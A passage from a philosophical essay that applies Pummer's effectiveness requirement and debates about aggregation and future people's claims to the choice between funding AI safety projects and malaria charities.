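The effectiveness requirement applies to comparisons between charities that do good without doing harm, and some work on AI safety may not meet that condition. Techniques that make AI systems easier to control can also make them more useful, which attracts investment and speeds up development. Research on how an AI system could cause a catastrophe might show someone how to cause one.

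Pummer describes a gamble with a 50 percent chance of saving 101 people and a 50 percent chance of killing 100. The expected result is a gain of half a life, so anyone who looks only at expected lives should take it. On a view with a constraint against doing harm, the gamble is wrong, because the reason not to kill people is stronger than the reason to save them. If killing counted three times as heavily as failing to save, for example, the expected harm would count as 150, against an expected benefit of 50.5.

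A safety project might have two chances in 10,000 of preventing an AI catastrophe and one chance in 10,000 of causing one. It would lower the overall risk, but with the same threefold weighting it would be wrong. A malaria charity rarely runs a comparable risk of killing anyone, so the constraint seems to favour it even if the safety project saves more lives in expectation.

The constraint may not be this strict here. Funding research that a company later misuses is very different from killing someone, since other people's decisions come between the donation and any deaths. Also, if the 101 and the 100 in Pummer's gamble are different people, the 100 can object that you risked their lives for the sake of others. By contrast, the safety project would endanger the same people it is meant to protect, and would leave each of them less likely to die in a catastrophe. They would each have reason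 to agree to it in advance, although nobody has asked them. Pummer doesn't discuss a case like this. At the least, a donor should subtract the chance of causing a catastrophe from the chance of preventing one before comparing the project with anything else.

### Whether the requirement holds at all

The argument so far relies on the effectiveness requirement. Sinclair (2018), in *Are we conditionally obligated to be effective altruists?*, rejects the reasoning that Pummer and Joe Horton use to support conditional duties of this kind, calling their approach "half-hearted non-consequentialism". In Sinclair's view, they presume that we should do the most good, then excuse people when doing so would require too great a sacrifice. A wholehearted non-consequentialist would drop this presumption and begin with the claims that people have on one another. On this approach, you must help a stranger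 who has a claim to your help, but otherwise helping is generous and optional, and you don't have to do it in the most effective way.

Sinclair allows that someone might rebuild the argument from rescue cases on this basis, but thinks it would prove much less. It would depend on extensive individual duties of rescue, which many people dispute. It would cover only help that people have a claim to, not every kind of beneficence. And when different people's claims conflict, it might not always require saving the greater number.

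Pummer's book answers part of Sinclair's objection. His requiring reasons come from harm to particular people, which brings him closer to an ethics of claims than the label "half-hearted" suggests. But he still holds that you would have to give up your money or your legs if you had no permitting reason to keep them, and Sinclair objects to this structure.

The implications for AI safety depend largely on who has claims. If people now alive have a claim to be rescued from a boulder, they also have a claim to be protected from a catastrophe. If they have no such claims, then on Sinclair's view a donor does nothing wrong by supporting a weak safety project or a weak malaria charity.

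### Two projects against the same catastrophe

No published work appears to apply Pummer's requirement to longtermist giving or AI safety. Muñoz comes closest, remarking that many of the causes Pummer lists in the book, a list that includes AI risk, offer no identifiable person a large expected benefit.

What follows is therefore an inference. Suppose two projects each need £1 million and aim to prevent the same AI catastrophe. One would cut the risk by two in a million and the other by one in a million. Neither would do harm, and the donor has no special tie to either. Everyone alive who would gain from the weaker project would gain twice as much from the stronger one.

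This resembles a no-conflict case. The same people stand to gain from both projects, so a permitting reason to help any of them supports the stronger project at least as well. The donor may still keep the money if giving it would be a large enough sacrifice, but it would be wrong to give it to the weaker project. A difference much smaller than two to one should be enough to make that choice wrong, if the donor could be confident of the difference.

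So the requirement is stricter for a donor choosing between AI safety projects than for one choosing between AI safety and malaria. Sinclair's worry about conflicts between different people doesn't arise in the choice between AI safety projects either, though one can still doubt whether those people have a claim to the donor's help. In practice, the requirement is hard to apply because two AI safety groups usually can't show which of them reduces the risk more, let alone by how much, whereas a malaria charity can estimate how many deaths its nets prevent.

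## Small chances, large numbers and people who may never exist

When a donor chooses between two projects to prevent the same AI catastrophe, everyone who could gain from the weaker project would gain more from the stronger one. Choosing between AI safety and malaria nets is harder, because the nets do a great deal for a few people while an AI safety donation improves everyone's chances by a tiny amount. To compare them, a follower of Pummer needs to know how much a tiny chance of rescue counts and whether such chances add up across people.

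### Help that will probably save no one

A 1/300 chance of saving 300 strangers saves slightly more people in expectation than a 99/100 chance of saving one (one rather than 0.99). Yet in chapter 5 of *The Rules of Rescue*, Pummer allows that you may be required to sacrifice less for it. He calls such cases "risky diffusion", where each of many people gets a small chance of survival and the attempt may well save nobody. If he is right, a donor who would have to give $500 for a near-certain chance of saving someone might be free to keep the money when an AI safety project offers the same expected benefit.

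This allowance concerns how much you must sacrifice. The number of people you could save still matters when you compare one risky rescue with another, and Pummer holds that a 1/300 chance of saving 600 people is better than a 1/300 chance of saving 300. Neither the allowance nor this judgment settles how a risky rescue compares with a nearly certain one.

Pummer poses an extreme version of that comparison in his review of Ord's book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. You can either save 100 people for certain or take a one-in-a-billion chance of preserving humanity's long-term potential by slightly reducing one existential risk. Even if preserving that potential is billions of times better than saving the 100, he writes, we may be reluctant to take the chance. But expected value maximisation implies that we must take it, as do many other views. To avoid such conclusions, we would have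 to give up at least one innocuous-looking principle about evaluating prospects.

A series of small trades shows why it is hard to refuse a tiny chance of an enormous benefit. Suppose you would always accept a 1 percent lower chance of success in return for a sufficiently better outcome. You start with saving 100 lives for certain, trade that for a 99 percent chance of something much better, and keep trading. After about 2,060 trades, your chance is down to one in a billion. If each prospect is better than the one before, this last prospect seems better than saving the 100 lives for certain. To avoid that conclusion, you must either say that at some point no outcome could be good enough to make up for a 1 percent lower chance, or deny that a chain of improvements always ends in something better than where it began.

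A donor who follows Pummer's 2024 paper, according to which future happiness gives us no requiring reasons, may avoid this dilemma. If we count only the eight billion people alive today, a one-in-a-billion chance of saving them amounts to eight lives in expectation, far fewer than 100. The donor would face the dilemma again if the catastrophe were a permanent dystopia, because its victims would have complaints. Eight lives in expectation is still more than most donations could save by surer means.

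### From agony to mild pain

Those eight expected lives are the sum of eight billion tiny chances, and philosophers disagree about when we may add up small things like this. Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, imagines a driverless train heading for an unconscious man. A bystander can stop it by pulling a lever, but this will make the passengers slightly late. It seems the bystander must pull the lever however many passengers there are.

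On full aggregation, enough delays would outweigh the man's death. On partial aggregation, no number of delays could, because a short delay is too minor to count against a death. Ten cases of quadriplegia, however, could outweigh one death. Defenders of limits on aggregation say nobody experiences the sum of all the delays, and that setting delays against a man's life is disrespectful to him.

Pummer stays neutral between full and partial aggregation in *The Rules of Rescue*, but his work on value leans towards full aggregation, mainly because of what he calls a spectrum argument. A slightly less intense pain that lasted 100 hours would be worse than an hour of agony. A pain slightly milder than that one, but again much longer, would be worse still. If we continue in this way, we reach a mild pain that lasts for an immense time and is worse than the hour of agony. In *Sorites on What Matters*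 (2022), Pummer notes that arguments of the same form apply to the severity and number of harms. Each step makes the harm slightly less severe but increases the number of people harmed, until we have moved from one death to a vast number of short delays. He calls these arguments puzzling because each premise seems true on its own.

You can reject the conclusion and still accept that a chain of worse and worse pains ends in something worse than it began with, but only by rejecting one of the steps. You must then say that some pain is so much worse than a slightly milder one that no amount of the milder pain could be as bad. This is an example of hypersensitivity, an extreme difference in value that depends wholly on a slight difference in the facts. Pummer argues in the interview for the Blog of the APA that there is no such thing. In his view, if two long pains differ only in that one is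 slightly more intense for a single second, neither can be vastly worse than the other. In February 2023 he had a book on the subject, *Hypersensitive Ethics*, under contract with Oxford University Press, but it doesn't appear to have come out yet.

The series of trades that ends in a one-in-a-billion chance has the same structure, though Pummer doesn't make this connection in the review or the interview. Someone who rejects hypersensitivity will find it hard to say where the trades should stop.

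All this is about which outcomes are worse. One could accept that enough delays are worse than a death and still deny that the bystander may let the man die. Curran discusses limits on aggregation that apply to what we must do rather than to which outcomes are worse. Pummer could accept such limits, since he doesn't base duties to help on promoting good outcomes. But a sharp cut-off in what we must do, between harms that count against a death and slightly smaller harms that don't, looks suspicious for much the same reason as a sharp cut-off in value.

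### Two people or eight billion

Suppose $6,000 could either save two people from malaria or cut by one in a billion the chance that an AI catastrophe kills all eight billion people now alive. The AI project saves eight lives in expectation, four times as many as the malaria charity. Under full aggregation, with no extra discount for risky diffusion, the effectiveness requirement would make it wrong to give to the malaria charity.

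On partial aggregation, the answer depends on how we measure people's claims. From the ex ante perspective, we look at how much a donation improves each person's chances. From the ex post perspective, we look at the harms people would actually suffer, whoever they turned out to be. Because those harms may never happen, we have to discount them, and the answer also depends on when we do so.

| How we measure claims | For the malaria charity | For the AI project | Partial aggregation favours |
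|---|---|---|---|
| By each person's chance of benefit | 2 people, each certain to survive with help | 8 billion people, each with a one-in-a-billion better chance | malaria charity |
| By the harm suffered, discounted before we ask which claims are too weak to count | 2 deaths at full weight | 8 billion deaths, each at a billionth of full weight | malaria charity |
| By the harm suffered, discounted after we ask which claims are too weak to count | 2 deaths | 8 billion deaths, which together count as 8 | AI project |

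Curran defends the malaria verdicts with a similar case. Arthur, a philanthropist, can either pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients or fund AI security research that would halve a one-in-a-million risk of a catastrophe killing all 100 million people in a country. The research would save 50 people in expectation. Curran argues that anyone who accepts partial aggregation must conclude that Arthur has to pay for the treatment rather than fund the research.

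Curran argues that the tiny chances don't count, using a test from the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve. Your claim to avoid a loss can compete with someone else's larger claim only if you would be allowed to refuse to bear that loss for their sake. Harry sees a child choking on the far side of a road with poor visibility. If he crosses, there is a very small chance that a car will kill him, but he must cross anyway. In Pummer's terms, this risk is too weak a permitting reason to excuse Harry. Curran infers that a tiny risk of death can't compete with a nearly certain death, however many people face the tiny risk.

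Curran argues that Arthur can't justify leaving the ten patients untreated by saying that the expected number of other deaths if he treats them is 50. Fifty deaths is not one of the possible outcomes, because either the catastrophe kills 100 million people or it doesn't happen and kills nobody. Arthur can't tell the patients that others will die if he helps them, since almost certainly nobody will. If each of the 100 million faced a separate risk, about 50 of them would die for lack of his help, and he could justify himself to the ten by telling them so.

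We could avoid this problem by discounting last, as in the bottom row of the table, so that the deaths count as deaths before we discount them. Curran thinks this order leads to absurd results. Suppose a new flight path would save a great many travellers time but create a tiny risk of a plane falling on the only inhabitant of a remote island. If we compare inconvenience with death before discounting, the travellers' inconvenience never counts, and we must forbid the flights. This is a serious objection, but a defender of AI safety could still think it worse to give no weight to eight billion people's interest in staying alive.

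Ord's estimate that the risk from AI is one in ten, rather than one in a million, doesn't help, because a $6,000 donation would still reduce the risk by one in a billion. As Curran says, the size of that reduction is what matters. But she allows that people facing a high risk may be so badly off that even small improvements in their chances deserve extra weight.

Pooling money raises a harder problem for partial aggregation. If the effects of donations add up, a million donors who each gave $6,000 would together cut the risk by one in 1,000, which is much harder to dismiss as negligible. So a government with $6 billion might be allowed to fund the AI project, while each of the million donors would have to give to the malaria charity. Curran doesn't discuss pooled donations, and it isn't clear why the answer should depend on whether the money comes from one donor or a million.

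### Malaria nets also spread small chances

The example treats the malaria donation as the certain rescue of two people. In practice, nobody knows which people would have died without a net. Suppose, more realistically, that $6,000 buys nets for 2,000 people and lowers each person's chance of dying by one in 1,000. The donation still saves two people in expectation, but each person's claim is now small.

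If we measure claims by each person's chance of benefit, the claims of people who would receive nets may be too weak to compete with that of a single patient who will die without a $6,000 operation. The donor would then have to pay for the operation instead of the nets, which few people who worry about effectiveness would accept. Curran concedes that her reasoning may rule out many current practices, including protection against natural disasters, and that some readers will take this as evidence against limits on aggregation.

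Nets look better if we consider the harm that people would actually suffer. Moreno (2022) explains why with two cases in *Does longtermism depend on questionable forms of aggregation?* In one, 1,000 people are on a ship, and you can lower the chance that it sinks and kills them all by 0.001. In the other, 1,000 people have a deadly disease, and you can lower each person's chance of dying by 0.001. You save one person in expectation in each case, but on the ship everyone survives or dies together, so you have only a one-in-1,000 chance of saving anybody. With the disease, the risks are independent, and the chance that you save at least one person is over 60 percent.

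If the risks are roughly independent, a donor who buys 2,000 nets has about an 86 percent chance of saving someone, by the same calculation. So nets spread small chances over many people, as risky diffusion does, but they probably save somebody. An AI catastrophe that would kill everyone is like the ship. The effect of Pummer's allowance about the 1/300 chance therefore depends on the reason for it. If you are allowed to sacrifice less because each person's chance is so small, the allowance weakens the case for both nets and AI safety. If the reason is that you will probably save nobody, it weakens the case for AI safety but barely affects the case for nets.

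Moreno's own position is more radical than partial aggregation. Moreno follows philosophers who deny that numbers count at all, and who would give one person the same chance of rescue as a group of five. On this view, we should look for the individual with the strongest claim. The person whose life is worst will almost certainly live in the far future, because so many people are still to come. But our chance of helping any particular future person is tiny, and AI alignment would affect them all together. Moreno concludes that we should focus on the near and medium term, though work against extinction can qualify if it has a high enough chance of success.

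Pummer holds that we must save two people rather than one, so he can't accept Moreno's starting point, but the contrast between the ship and the disease doesn't depend on it.

Greaves and MacAskill reply, as Moreno reports, that a natural disaster threatening millions of people justifiably overrides minor moral constraints, and that any theory able to explain this will end up supporting longtermism. Moreno answers that people who reject aggregation can still support saving the greater number if everyone would have agreed to that policy beforehand, without knowing which group they would be in.

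That answer could support the AI project. If none of the eight billion people knew who would catch malaria, each would have a two-in-eight-billion chance of benefiting from the donation that saves two lives. The AI project would give each of them an eight-in-eight-billion chance, so everyone would prefer it. But Moreno requires the ignorance to be real, and families in malarial regions know that they are in much more danger from malaria than families in Zurich. People now alive also couldn't make such an agreement with all future generations, because they would know in advance that the policy gave them low priority.

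### What people who are never born could lose

In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, Curran argues that longtermism is largely incompatible with contractualism, a theory on which we must be able to justify our acts to each person they affect. She grants that future people have claims just as living people do, but finds those claims too weak to compete with the claims of the living. Full aggregation, which adds up everyone's claims, avoids this result. If we accept it, it matters a great deal whether people who might never be born have claims at all.

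Pummer bases duties to help on preventing harm. He doubts that we must provide pure benefits, which are good things that don't spare anyone a harm, such as a paid holiday for a contented stranger. A happy life that never begins is at most a pure benefit we failed to provide, and no one exists who went without it. A premature death also means missing out on future happiness, but it happens to someone who has a life to lose. So people who are never born don't suffer the kind of loss that grounds a duty of rescue, although the world might have been better with them in it.

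Hypersensitivity bears on whether it would have been better. The procreation asymmetry, according to which creating happy lives isn't good in itself, implies that it would not. In the interview, Pummer says that his argument would rule out the asymmetry if reductionism about personal identity is true. Reductionism, which he takes from Parfit, is roughly the view that a person's continued existence consists only in physical and psychological connections, such as memories.

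Imagine 60 years of happiness and ten years of misery. If they belong to one life, it is probably worth living overall, and according to the asymmetry, creating it makes the world neither better nor worse. If they belong to two people, the happy life adds nothing good and the miserable one makes things worse. Across a trillion such cases, the difference would be enormous. But on reductionism, whether the happy and miserable years belong to one person could depend on a slight difference in how many memories connect them. An extreme difference in value would then depend wholly on a slight difference in the facts, which Pummer says never happens. He adds that matters are more complicated if it can be indeterminate whether there is one life or two.

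If the argument works, it removes one of the doubts Pummer raised in 2020 about whether preventing extinction is so important. The natural alternative to the asymmetry is that happy lives make the world better, so losing trillions of them would be very bad. The argument also counts against an idea he took seriously in the review, that no number of wonderful lives could make up for certain kinds of misery. It may even limit the asteroid argument. Pummer asks in the interview whether doing harm, rather than allowing it, is a matter of degree. If it is, a slight difference in how we bring about a harm couldn't make an extreme moral difference.

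None of this makes future happiness a requiring reason. The 2024 view concerns complaints rather than the value of outcomes. Its distinction is between happiness and suffering, wherever they occur, rather than between lives worth living and lives that aren't. If we moved the ten years of misery from one life to another, someone would still suffer them, and we would still have a requiring reason not to create that suffering. Pummer could therefore reject the asymmetry about value and still hold that we have no duty to create happy people.

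Rejecting hypersensitivity also allows suffering to count heavily against survival. If enough happiness can outweigh any amount of misery, the reverse is also true. For example, if it takes a million wonderful lives to make up for one miserable life, a future in which one person in 100,000 is miserable would be worse than no future.

Full aggregation makes even mild suffering important. Suppose that a death counts as much as a million days (about 2,700 years) of mild pain. The deaths of all eight billion people alive today would count as much as 80 days of mild pain for each of the 100 trillion future people in Greaves and colleagues' estimate. On the 2024 view, that pain counts against preventing extinction. Partial aggregation would let us disregard the mild pain. But on most ways of measuring claims, it would also let us disregard the eight billion tiny chances that made the AI project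 look better than saving two people from malaria.
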